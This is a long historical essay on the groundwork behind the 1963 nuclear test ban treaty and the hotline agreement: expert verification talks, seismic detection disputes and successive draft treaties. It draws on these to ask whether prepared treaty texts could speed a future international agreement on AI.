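# Prepared treaty texts and groundwork behind fast arms control agreements, and what they imply for AI

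## The two agreements of 1963 and how long they took

In the summer of 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union made two agreements about the dangers of nuclear weapons. A memorandum of 20 June set up the hotline, a direct telegraph line between Washington and Moscow. A treaty of 5 August, with the United Kingdom as its third founding party, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein 1966), a study based on negotiating records and interviews with participants, calls the treaty the first major arms control agreement formally concluded between East and West. Both agreements came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The delegations in Moscow finished writing the treaty in ten days, but their governments had been negotiating over nuclear tests on and off since the mid-1950s.

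The crisis lasted thirteen days, from 16 to 28 October 1962, according to the National Archives' *Cuban Missile Crisis*. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had secretly agreed with Fidel Castro that summer to station nuclear missiles in Cuba, and on 14 October an American spy plane photographed the launch sites. President John F. Kennedy's military chiefs argued for an air strike followed by an invasion. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. Khrushchev sent two messages with different terms within a day of each other, and Kennedy decided to answer only the first, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy had offered a guarantee not to attack Cuba, and his brother Robert had privately told the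 Soviet ambassador that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey. Both leaders brought up arms control in the letters they exchanged at the end of the crisis, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of the official American record.

A shock is a sudden event, such as a crisis or an accident, that raises political demand for an agreement. The test ban had already had one in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini atoll in the Pacific with a force of about 15 megatons, almost double the prediction. Its fallout gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, radiation sickness. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water* describes the accident as one of the events that gave the danger of fallout "concrete and human meaning".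 Talks on a ban began fourteen months after the explosion, but the treaty was not signed until 1963, nine years after it.

### What the governments signed

The treaty is short, with a preamble and five articles. Article I, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, commits each party "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" nuclear explosions in the three environments at any place under its jurisdiction or control. The ban covers peaceful explosions as well as weapon tests because, as Acting Secretary of State George Ball explained to Kennedy, telling them apart would have required additional controls. Underground explosions remain legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that sets them off. Parties also may not encourage or take part in banned explosions by others.

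Any state may join the treaty, though France and China stayed out. An amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including all three founders, so each founder has a veto. The treaty has no end date, but a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty does not provide for inspectors, monitoring stations or an organisation to run them, though the negotiators had spent years arguing about all of these.

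The hotline memorandum is shorter still, apart from its technical annex. In three paragraphs the two governments agreed to establish the link for use in emergencies "as soon as technically feasible", and each made itself responsible for keeping its own end running and for getting messages promptly to its head of government. The annex, which appears in full in the Aerospace Corporation's 2021 copy of the *Memorandum of Understanding*, settles the practical details in seven points:

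- Messages would go by a telegraph wire through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio circuit through Tangier would serve the operators for coordination and stand in if the wire failed.
- Moscow would write in Russian and Washington in English, so each government gave the other four sets of teleprinters for its own language, free of charge. The Soviet Union paid the United States for its encoding machines.
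- The Soviet Union would rent the wire from Moscow to Helsinki and the United States the wire from Washington to London. They would split the cost of the stretch between.

The link between Washington and Moscow did not include a telephone, although the Office of the Historian's article on the crisis describes one. The memorandum took effect on the day Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin signed it in Geneva, and the line was in service on 30 August, according to We Are The Mighty's *Today in military history*. In the *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that wider measures would follow.

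### Verification and the two kinds of test ban

Most of the dispute over a test ban was about verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement. A government can do some of this from its own territory, because wind carries radioactive debris from open-air explosions across borders, where aircraft can collect it. An underground explosion may leave nothing to detect from abroad except a tremor, which could also come from an earthquake. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a declassified background paper by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), sets out the American position that seismic signals alone would leave a significant number of underground events unidentified, and that a ban covering underground tests therefore required a limited number of on-site inspections each year.

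*Verification and implementation*, a teaching unit from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, distinguishes routine on-site inspections, in which inspectors visit on a fixed schedule, from "challenge" inspections, in which they visit the place of a suspected violation. The inspections at issue in the test ban talks were closer to challenge inspections, because inspectors would visit after an unexplained tremor. The Soviet government maintained for most of the period that each country's own instruments were enough, and Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies.

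The dispute concerned only one of two possible treaties. A comprehensive ban would forbid nuclear tests everywhere, including underground, and the American government thought it required inspections. A three-environment ban would forbid tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allow them underground. By the State Department's account, both sides accepted that their existing systems could police those three environments adequately. The American government had suggested such a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Most of the negotiating was over the comprehensive ban, but the governments signed the three-environment ban. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) notes that the 1963 treaty left open three more decades of underground testing and that diplomats did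 not complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996.

### Private drafts, tabled drafts and agreed text

Groundwork is everything done before the final negotiation that the negotiators could use. It includes technical findings, earlier proposals, positions that officials have already cleared inside their own governments, and draft text. Draft text is easy to overrate, because the usefulness of the same wording to a negotiator can vary greatly depending on who supports it.

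A private draft is treaty language that people outside government have written and no state has adopted. Even a good one is no evidence of what any government would sign. A tabled draft is treaty language that a government has formally put before other governments. It shows what one side was prepared to propose, usually after its ministries have fought over the wording. Agreed text is treaty language that the opposing governments have provisionally accepted, though they may still refuse to sign or ratify it.

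The three-environment test ban took eleven months to go from a submitted draft to an agreed text. On 27 August 1962 the United States and the United Kingdom submitted their draft, ENDC/59, to the Eighteen-Nation Committee, a disarmament body that had been meeting in Geneva since March with five NATO members, five Warsaw Pact members and eight non-aligned states. The Soviet Union rejected it. When talks opened in Moscow in July 1963, the Soviet delegation brought its own draft. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, reported in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* that he had suggested going through both drafts article by article. The heads of the three delegations initialed the agreed text of the whole treaty on 25 July.

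Governments sometimes draft proposals that they never formally present. In early 1963 the eight non-aligned members of the Committee had compromise proposals ready but held them back, apparently because American and Soviet diplomats had pressured the eight governments in their capitals, Jacobson and Stein write. Alva Myrdal of Sweden made most of the details public that May. Officials had written the proposals, so they were not private drafts, but no government had formally committed itself to them in front of the others.

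### Ten days, nine months or five years

The figure of ten days is correct if counted from the first meeting to the initialling. The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963) records that Harriman and the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, arrived on 14 July, that Khrushchev presided over the first meeting on 15 July, and that his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, continued the talks until the initialling on 25 July. The first session ran from 3:00 to 6:20 p.m., according to Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives twelve days, presumably counting from 14 July through 25 July inclusive. Other starting points give very different figures.

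| Starting point | Date | Time to the initialled treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow talks open | 15 July 1963 | 10 days |
| Kennedy announces the talks | 10 June 1963 | 45 days |
| Cuban missile crisis ends | 28 October 1962 | 270 days |
| US and UK table the August 1962 draft | 27 August 1962 | 332 days |
| Expert talks on detecting tests open | 1 July 1958 | 5 years and 24 days |
| Soviet Union first proposes a test ban | 10 May 1955 | 8 years and 76 days |

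The dates don't fit well with the idea that two governments, frightened by the crisis, wrote a treaty in the 270 days after it. The August 1962 draft had been put forward seven weeks before the crisis began, and after the crisis the governments worked only intermittently towards the treaty they eventually signed. Through the winter they argued about how many on-site inspections a comprehensive ban would need, and from the middle of March the Eighteen-Nation Committee normally gave the test ban only one of its three weekly meetings.

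But the longer counts have problems too. Jacobson and Stein start from the summer of 1958, when experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect tests, and count five years. The State Department and the JFK Library start in May 1955 and count eight. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* claims more than seventeen years, but its first milestone is a United Nations vote of December 1946, which was less than seventeen years before the treaty and concerned a different subject, the control of atomic energy facilities. Even the five-year count includes much work on a comprehensive ban that nobody signed in 1963. Not all of that work should count as preparation for the treaty that resulted, and some of it may only have hardened positions.

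The count could also include the 77 days between the initialling and the treaty's entry into force. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority in the US Senate, which held extensive hearings and then debated it on the floor for almost three weeks. Approving the text took several times as long as the Moscow talks.

The hotline agreement was signed 235 days after the end of the Cuban missile crisis. The shock looks like a better explanation here, because the crisis had exposed the communication problem that the hotline was meant to fix. But the United States had already proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in April 1962, six months before the missiles were discovered, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' site. The two sides signed the agreement 76 days after the Soviet delegate announced, on 5 April 1963, that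 his government was ready to consider a link.

So the speed of the 1963 agreements has at least two possible explanations, the shock and the groundwork, and we can't choose between them from the elapsed times alone. We would also need to know whether the two governments would have moved as fast without the groundwork and, if not, which parts of it saved time and what else was needed to get a signature. The same questions apply to artificial intelligence. Treaty texts and verification studies for it already exist, but it is uncertain whether they are what governments would need to reach an agreement quickly after a future shock.

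### Timeline, 1955 to October 1963

- **10 May 1955:** The Soviet Union proposes an end to nuclear tests as part of a general disarmament plan.
- **1 July to 21 August 1958:** Experts from eight countries meet in Geneva and report on how to detect tests.
- **31 October 1958:** The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union open treaty negotiations in Geneva. All three soon stop testing.
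- **1 September 1961:** The Soviet Union resumes testing. The United States follows two weeks later.
- **29 January 1962:** The three-power conference adjourns without a treaty.
- **14 March 1962:** The Eighteen-Nation Committee opens in Geneva.
- **18 April 1962:** An American disarmament outline includes rapid communications between heads of government.
- **27 August 1962:** The United States and the United Kingdom table the August 1962 draft.
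- **16 to 28 October 1962:** The Cuban missile crisis.
- **12 December 1962:** An American working paper proposes communications links between capitals as a measure that could stand alone.
- **5 April 1963:** The Soviet Union declares itself ready to consider a direct link.
- **10 June 1963:** Kennedy announces that three-power talks on a test ban will take place in Moscow.
- **20 June 1963:** American and Soviet representatives sign the hotline memorandum.
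- **2 July 1963:** Khrushchev calls for a three-environment ban.
- **15 to 25 July 1963:** The Moscow talks produce the treaty text, and the heads of delegation initial it.
- **5 August 1963:** The three foreign ministers sign the treaty in Moscow.
- **24 September 1963:** The US Senate consents to ratification by 80 votes to 19.
- **10 October 1963:** The treaty enters into force.

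## What the expert talks of 1958 settled and left open

The technical groundwork for a test ban began with the Conference of Experts, a meeting of scientists from eight countries in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. They agreed on methods for detecting nuclear explosions and on a worldwide network of about 180 stations that would use them. Less than five months later the American government told the Soviet government that the findings on underground tests were too optimistic, and nobody built the network.

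### An offer that Washington expected Moscow to refuse

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing if the United States and Britain did the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to start one. President Dwight Eisenhower answered on 8 April with a letter repeating an earlier suggestion that experts from both sides study how to monitor a ban. Jacobson and Stein write that his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, apparently drafted the letter himself and thought the Soviets were extremely unlikely to accept. Khrushchev refused at first, arguing that experts could contribute nothing until governments had agreed. Eisenhower tried again on 28 April, in a letter that the State Department sent without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons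 development. Khrushchev accepted on 9 May, to the surprise of most American policy-makers.

Nobody in Washington had worked out what should follow if the experts agreed. The Soviet government insisted that an agreed report would oblige the governments to stop testing, which the American government denied. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U. S. S. R*, wrote on 10 June that the talks would go ahead "without commitment as to the final decision" on how a test suspension related to other disarmament measures that he considered more important. Leaving that decision open let the talks start while his officials were still divided over whether they wanted a ban.

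A single Western panel, from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, met delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. James Fisk, a vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, led the Western side, and the geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet side. The Eisenhower administration chose American scientists with a balance of views on a test ban and left out those with the strongest views. Dulles told the American scientists to treat the work as purely technical and sent only junior diplomats with them. The Soviet delegation included Semyon Tsarapkin, the senior diplomat who signed the hotline memorandum five years later.

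Scoville, who advised the Western delegation, writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the Soviets spent the first two days of the talks trying to get a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. They then asked for a day's delay, apparently to get instructions, and dropped the demand.

### What each method could detect

The experts examined four methods of detecting explosions in the air, under water and underground, and discussed explosions at very high altitudes separately. They measured an explosion's power, or yield, in kilotons, each equal to a thousand tons of TNT. The figures in the table come from Scoville.

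| Method | Agreed capability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic (pressure waves in air or water) | One kiloton in the air, up to an altitude of 30 km and perhaps 50 km; even small explosions in the ocean from 10,000 km away | Meteors, volcanoes and undersea disturbances sometimes give similar signals; no use underground |
| Radioactive debris | One kiloton in the air below 10 km, using ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 km apart | Ground samples take 5 to 20 days and locate the explosion poorly; aircraft take 2 to 5 days |
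| Seismic (tremors) | Identifies at least 90% of five-kiloton disturbances and locates them within about five miles | Identifies one-kiloton explosions only in unusually good conditions, with quiet stations within 1,000 km |
| Radio (the pulse from gamma rays) | Explosions on or above the ground, at great range | Hard to tell from lightning beyond 1,000 km; shielding might suppress the signal |
| High altitude (satellites, light, effects on the upper atmosphere) | In theory, satellites could detect explosions hundreds of thousands of kilometres away | No experimental data to work from, so the experts recommended nothing |

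The Soviet scientists generally argued from theory that detection was easy, and the Western scientists argued from measurements that it was hard. When the Soviets proposed long ranges for the acoustic method, three Western scientists spent a night analyzing more than 200 observations of past tests and showed that the real ranges were much shorter. The Soviets accepted the shorter ranges with only minor changes.

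The experts argued for weeks over how to collect debris, the only conclusive proof of a nuclear explosion. The Western scientists wanted to use aircraft, but the Soviets were wary of anything that resembled spy flights. The two sides eventually agreed that a country's own aircraft could collect samples over its territory, on routes fixed in advance and with foreign observers on board.

Seismic waves were the only means of detecting deep underground explosions, and the difficulty was to tell the explosions from earthquakes. The experts relied on what they called first motion. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every station should first move up. An earthquake usually pulls in some directions, so at some stations the ground first moves down. The experts had very little evidence for applying this to nuclear tests. Only one deep underground nuclear explosion had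 ever taken place, a 1.7-kiloton American shot called Rainier, in Nevada in September 1957, and they extrapolated from it to explosions of every other size.

### From the methods to a network

The number of stations depended mostly on the smallest underground explosion the network had to identify. Setting that threshold was a political choice about acceptable risk, and the American government had not made it. When the physicist Hans Bethe presented a study of a test ban to the National Security Council that April, the council spent about five of its forty-five minutes on detection.

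Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 posts, apparently spaced to suit the acoustic method. The Western scientists calculated that these would identify 90% of 20-kiloton underground explosions, but only 50% at five kilotons and 5% at one kiloton. Two American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, then calculated that identifying 90% at one kiloton, with five stations recording a clear first motion each time, would take about 650 posts. On 5 August William Penney of the British delegation presented a compromise of about 170 posts, intended to reliably identify explosions of five kilotons or more.

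Fisk tried desperately to find out from Washington whether Penney's network would be an acceptable risk, but got no answer. He suggested a report that described all three networks and the strengths and limits of each, but Fedorov would agree only to a report with one. The two sides settled on a version of Penney's network on 11 August, so a handful of scientists had in effect chosen the threshold for their governments.

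The experts recommended 160 to 170 posts on land, 60 of them on islands, and about 10 ships. Posts would stand about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake regions, about 1,700 in quieter parts of the continents and 2,000 to 3,500 in quieter ocean areas. Scoville expected 15 to 20 of the posts to be in the Soviet Union. Each post would need about 30 specialists plus supporting staff, which meant roughly 5,000 specialists worldwide. Jacobson and Stein judge that the organisation the United States later proposed for monitoring a ban would have been far larger than any existing international body.

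The experts were much vaguer about on-site inspections. They estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from underground explosions of about five kilotons, and wrote that the control organisation "can send an inspection group" to the site of a suspicious event. They did not settle whether it had to send one or who would decide. An inspection might also find little. After the Rainier test, investigators who knew exactly where the bomb had gone off took more than two months to find radioactive material. Fedorov also wanted to recommend how many foreigners should work at each post, but the Western scientists refused to discuss this because they considered it political.

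Scoville thought the Soviets had made large concessions on aircraft, the number of posts and the principle of inspection. He also concluded that they would openly abandon a ban rather than risk being caught testing in secret. He was a participant judging his opponents' intentions, but the Soviet Union did announce its return to testing in 1961.

### The findings on underground tests come apart

The United States kept testing until 30 October 1958, the day before the diplomats began negotiating. Its last series included eight underground explosions, two of which, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons), gave good seismic records. With three explosions to work from instead of one, American seismologists revised two of the assumptions behind the Geneva report.

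The seismologists lowered their estimate of Rainier's seismic magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06 because the original figure had left out three nearby stations that recorded nothing. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale and weak earthquakes far outnumber strong ones, so even this small correction meant that many more earthquakes would resemble an explosion of a given yield. The seismologists also concluded that first motion had to be three times as strong as the background noise for a reliable reading, rather than twice, as the experts had assumed.

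On 5 January 1959 the American delegation told the Soviets that the number of unidentified earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more would be at least ten times higher than the experts had estimated. Later that month Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told a Senate subcommittee that the number was probably 700 to 3,000 a year. The Soviets refused to reopen the experts' report. Tsarapkin complained that either side could endlessly produce new data to suit its purposes. The complaint was convenient for him, but the difficulty was real, because scientists routinely revise estimates based on one measurement, and these estimates were now the agreed basis of a negotiation.

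The other blow came after Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and a firm opponent of a test ban, asked scientists to find ways to evade the network. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, Richard's brother, calculated that if a bomb were set off in a large enough cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of deforming permanently. He estimated that this "decoupling" could weaken the tremor by a factor of 300. Bethe had argued at Geneva that such muffling would not work, but he accepted Latter's theory and put the factor at 700.

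It was unclear whether anyone could dig such a hole, since hiding a ten-kiloton explosion would take a spherical cavity 360 feet across and 3,000 feet underground. The government did not publish the theory until December 1959, partly because it feared teaching the Soviets how to cheat. For most of that year, sceptics of the ban therefore had to base their public arguments on the earthquake data, though many of them were more worried about cavities.

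### One working group agrees and another fails

In the spring of 1959, after Eisenhower had proposed starting with a ban on atmospheric tests alone, the governments agreed to send scientists back to Geneva. Technical Working Group I met in June to discuss detecting tests at high altitude, for which the Conference of Experts had recommended no equipment. The United States had set off five nuclear devices at high altitude in August and September 1958, the first two while the Conference of Experts was still meeting. The Western scientists considered only those two directly relevant, and nobody had yet built the detection instruments the group was discussing. The American delegation, under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, again had no instructions about cost or acceptable risk. The Soviets resisted any conclusion more pessimistic than those of 1958.

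The group still produced a joint report, which assessed detection by satellites and from ground posts and recommended techniques and instruments for the diplomats to consider. On some points the group listed alternatives and let the diplomats choose, much as Fisk had wanted to do the year before.

Technical Working Group II met late in 1959 to discuss underground tests. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical disputes over a comprehensive test ban treaty, describes how the talks broke down. The Soviets objected that the Americans had not recorded Logan and Blanca with the type of seismograph that the experts had specified. They had a better argument about how the Americans calculated the magnitudes. The Americans had included readings from the "shadow zone", about 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where seismic waves arrive weakly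 because of the structure of the earth's upper mantle. These readings lowered the average, and the Soviets wanted to leave them out.

Then Bethe and Latter presented the cavity theory. Bethe later recalled that the Soviets "seemed stunned" by it, since it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. After several meetings, the Soviets conceded that the theory was valid but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice. They also wanted to inspect only sites where the signals showed positive signs of an explosion, and the Western scientists replied that no such signs existed. The group could not write a joint statement, so it reported its proceedings with one annex of agreed improvements and three giving the separate views of the Soviet, British and American delegations.

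The political consequences of each group's findings explain the difference between the two groups better than scarce data does, because Group I also had very little data. Satellites do not need access to anyone's territory, and the Soviet Union had already offered to launch some for the purpose. Group I also avoided the question of what evidence would justify calling an event a nuclear test. In Group II, every pessimistic estimate implied more unexplained tremors, which strengthened the case for more foreign inspection of Soviet territory. Panofsky told Congress in 1960 that the Soviets therefore had an interest in viewing any control system "in the best possible light". American officials who disliked a test ban had the opposite interest, because they could use pessimistic estimates against it.

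### Research on detection

Late in 1958 the White House appointed a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to see whether the network could be repaired. The panel reported in March 1959 that putting 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10, and using evidence besides first motion, would recover part of the lost capability. It also recommended spending more than $52 million on research over two years. American seismology had been receiving about $0.7 million a year in national support, according to Richards and Zavales. The programme that followed, Project Vela, received about $51 million for its first two fiscal years. Among other things, it supplied modern instruments to about 125 stations around the world in exchange for copies of their records.

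For nearly three years the researchers could not run the most useful experiment, another underground nuclear explosion, because all three governments had stopped testing. Early in 1960 they tested the cavity theory with chemical explosives and found that it worked, though with a factor lower than 300. Preparing a nuclear test was much harder. A cavity for an explosion of just 100 tons was expected to cost $3.2 million and take almost a year. By mid-1964 the US government had spent more than that and had not started building it.

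Testing resumed in September 1961, and the results were mixed. That December, stations as far away as Japan and Sweden detected a small American explosion in New Mexico. But American scientists calculated from its signals that it had happened 80 miles down, when the true depth was 1,200 feet. If they had not known it was an explosion, they would have taken it for an earthquake.

The Americans had been estimating the number of Soviet earthquakes from records made in 1932 and 1936. By mid-1962 they had used newer records to cut their estimate of shallow earthquakes per year from about 100 to 40 above magnitude 4.75, and from about 600 to 170 above magnitude 4. Jacobson and Stein think this was the first time the United States had adequate technical information for its negotiating position, almost four years after the experts signed their report. By 1963 the American government believed it could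 monitor underground tests from outside the Soviet Union as well as it had expected in 1958 to monitor them with stations inside.

### How far off the estimates were

Even the improved estimates were too gloomy. Richards and Zavales compare Romney's figures from 1959 and 1960 with those that seismologists accepted later:

| Quantity | Romney's estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more worldwide, per year | 20,000 | 7,500 |
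| Smallest magnitude that a dense global network could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Explosion in Nevada that produces magnitude 4.75 | 19 kilotons | 10 kilotons |
| Earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China indistinguishable from five kilotons, per year | 100 to 500 | about zero |

The figures for Nevada come from formulas that relate magnitude (m) to yield in kilotons (Y). Romney apparently used m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y, and a 1981 study found m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y. In 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, believing this meant about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the figure but also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests. Neither government knew how strict the limit would have been for Soviet testing. The rock at the main Soviet test site transmits tremors better, and the relation there turned out to be m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, so magnitude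 4.75 corresponds to only 2.5 kilotons.

The 1958 network would have been better than anyone claimed at the time. In the revised version of their paper, Richards and Zavales conclude from comparisons with other networks that it could have monitored the whole world down to about magnitude 3. The stated requirement was magnitude 4, so the network would have been about ten times more sensitive than required.

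This judgement relies on hindsight and does not vindicate the experts' reasoning. First motion proved very unreliable, because the first waves often emerge so gradually from the noise that nobody can tell whether the ground moved up or down. The method that worked compares waves that travel through the earth with waves that spread along its surface, because explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes do. James Brune and his colleagues published strong evidence for this in June 1963, too late to affect the negotiations. A government that built the network in 1959 would have relied on a method seismologists had yet to develop, though the network's records would probably have helped them develop it sooner.

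### What survived to 1963

The 1963 treaty included none of the network. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its consent to control posts with foreign staff on its territory, and the treaty left each country to watch the others with its own instruments. Fedorov had argued for this arrangement in the first days of the conference, and Fisk had argued against it.

The findings on detecting tests in the air and the oceans lasted best. Nobody seriously reopened them, and in 1963 both sides could take for granted that they would notice most tests there. The American government already knew much of this, because it had run its own detection system since 1947. The conference mainly added the agreement of Soviet scientists, which made it harder for either government to dispute the findings later.

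The technical case for including outer space was weaker. In 1962 an American panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, still thought tests there would be hard to detect, despite Group I's report. But the director of ACDA, William Foster, told senators that year that inspections on Soviet territory would improve detection in space only modestly. There was little reason to hold up a treaty over such inspections.

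The experts left the negotiators with an unresolved dispute over underground tests, and some of their work probably made it harder to resolve. The figure of 170 to 180 posts remained the basis of the talks for three years. Researchers in Project Vela looked mainly for improvements that would fit the 1958 system, because officials assumed that the Soviet Union would never allow more access than that system required. Some of the scientists considered this restriction a major handicap. The three-environment ban avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests.

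## The draft test ban treaties of 1958 to 1962

On 31 October 1958, ten weeks after the experts signed their report, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union opened the Conference on the Discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon Tests in Geneva to write a treaty. By the end of 1959 they had agreed on a preamble, seventeen articles and an annex, and the conference adjourned in January 1962 after 353 meetings. The negotiators of 1963 used hardly any of this text and worked instead from a four-page draft that American officials had approved in August 1962 as a fallback.

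### Seventeen articles about an organisation

On the opening day the Soviet delegation submitted a brief draft that did little more than commit the three governments to stop testing. The Western governments also wanted the treaty to set up a system for checking compliance, and most of the text that was eventually agreed dealt with this. The first article contained the ban, and most of the rest described a control organisation with a commission of member states, a single administrator, a network of detection posts and a regular conference of all the parties. Under a review article, the parties would reconsider matters such as the number of inspections, first after two years and then annually. The remaining articles covered formalities such as signature and ratification.

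The negotiators agreed to create the organisation before they agreed who would run it. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over sending inspection teams, and the Western governments thought a veto would make inspection worthless. The organisation's usefulness depended on the points that were still open after seventeen articles. An American position paper of 23 March 1960, *Draft Paper with Eisenhower's Revisions* (1960), lists them: the number of inspections, parts of the staffing and voting rules, the composition of the commission, the rules for peaceful explosions and the order in which the posts would be built.

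### The threshold treaty of 1960

By early 1960 the American government no longer believed it could police small underground tests. On 11 February it proposed, orally and without a draft, a treaty limited to tests the parties could monitor. It would cover underground explosions above seismic magnitude 4.75, with a quota of on-site inspections, while scientists from the three countries worked on detecting smaller ones. The Soviet delegation at first insisted on a comprehensive ban, but on 19 March it accepted the threshold on condition that all three governments also stop testing below it during the research.

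Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator, wanted this moratorium to last four or five years. He also said that the parties should not automatically be free to test again if the research failed, but the Western governments insisted that they should be. Under the Soviet terms, the ban on smaller tests could have become permanent even if no one had found a way to check it.

Senior officials in Washington argued over the offer for two days. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed it. James Douglas, the deputy secretary of defense, argued that international inspectors in the Soviet Union would be worth more to the United States than further testing, and Eisenhower sided with him. The terms in the paper of 23 March were a threshold treaty, a research programme that included nuclear explosions, and separate declarations by the three governments that they would not conduct smaller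 tests for an agreed period. A footnote records that Eisenhower would not commit the United States beyond 20 January 1961, when his successor took office. He and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, made the offer public on 29 March, and on 3 May the Soviet delegation conditionally accepted most of it.

Jacobson and Stein judge that by 12 May, when the conference broke off for a summit in Paris, the three governments had a treaty framework acceptable to all of them. They still had to settle the number of inspections, the length of the moratorium and what would happen when it ended. But on 1 May the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Khrushchev refused to go on with the summit unless Eisenhower condemned such flights, and Eisenhower would not. On 27 May Tsarapkin told the conference that there would be no Soviet research programme.

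The research programme was in trouble before the Paris summit opened, so the U-2 incident may not fully explain the failure. On 14 May a Soviet scientist said that his country would run no experiments on hiding explosions in cavities. The Americans insisted on these experiments, which might have shown that some tests were impossible to detect. If the Soviet government feared that result, it had reason to dislike the programme whatever happened at the summit.

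The talks continued with little result. On 26 July the Soviet delegation finally proposed a number of inspections, three a year. For the first stage of the network, the United States wanted 21 posts in the Soviet Union and the Soviet government offered 15. The Americans wanted inspections to start after two years, and the Soviets after four.

The conference adopted one more piece of text that October, on the privileges and immunities of the control organisation. It was meant to protect the organisation's staff, but the organisation was never set up. Tsarapkin called the text "another step towards a treaty", according to the New Zealand newspaper Press, in *Pact to Ban A-Tests* (1960). The three governments adopted no other treaty language after the summit collapsed.

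### How the agreed text lost its value

President Kennedy asked for a delay when he took office so that his administration could review the American position. On 18 April 1961 the Western governments tabled a complete draft. The copy they sent to the United Nations with their *Letter dated 3 June 1961 from the Permanent Representatives* (United Kingdom and United States, 1961) is 75 pages long, including its annex. The draft provided for a commission of eleven states, four from each side and three non-aligned. The Western governments envisaged 19 control posts in the Soviet Union and 12 to 20 inspections there each year.

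By then the Soviet government was attacking the use of a neutral official to head any international body. Khrushchev had fallen out with the Secretary-General of the United Nations, Dag Hammarskjöld, over the civil conflict in the Congo, and had demanded changes at the top of the UN Secretariat. The Soviet delegation made the same demand in Geneva in 1961, calling for three administrators, one from each bloc and one neutral, in place of the single administrator it had previously accepted. Since the three would have to act together, the Soviet member could block any decision.

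Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna that June and said afterwards, as quoted in Time, that "no hope emerged with respect to the deadlocked Geneva conference". Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, offered further concessions in the last days of August, including a procedure for dismissing the administrator. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September.

The agreed articles were of little use after that. Governments had accepted them only provisionally, and nearly all of them depended on an international organisation that the Soviet government no longer wanted. A conference can spend years refining details that all lose their value if one side drops the idea behind them. In March 1962 a sub-committee of the Eighteen-Nation Committee, with the same three members, took over the three-power conference's work, according to *The period of the conference on the discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon tests*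 (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, 1970).

### Proposals for a smaller ban

The idea of banning only some tests had a separate history, and governments put much less negotiating time into it.

| Date | Proposed by | Tests covered | Verification | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 1959 | United States | Atmosphere, up to 50 km | Simplified international control, no automatic on-site inspection | Refused; Khrushchev wanted to stop all tests |
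| 11 February 1960 | United States | Tests that could be monitored, including underground above magnitude 4.75 | International posts and a quota of inspections | Accepted with a moratorium on smaller tests, then lost after the summit |
| 3 September 1961 | United States and United Kingdom | Atmosphere | Each country's own instruments | Refused; no moratorium on underground tests |
| 28 November 1961 | Soviet Union | Three environments, with a moratorium underground | Each country's own instruments | Refused; no check on underground tests |
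| 27 August 1962 | United States and United Kingdom | Three environments | Each country's own instruments | Refused; underground tests would stay legal |

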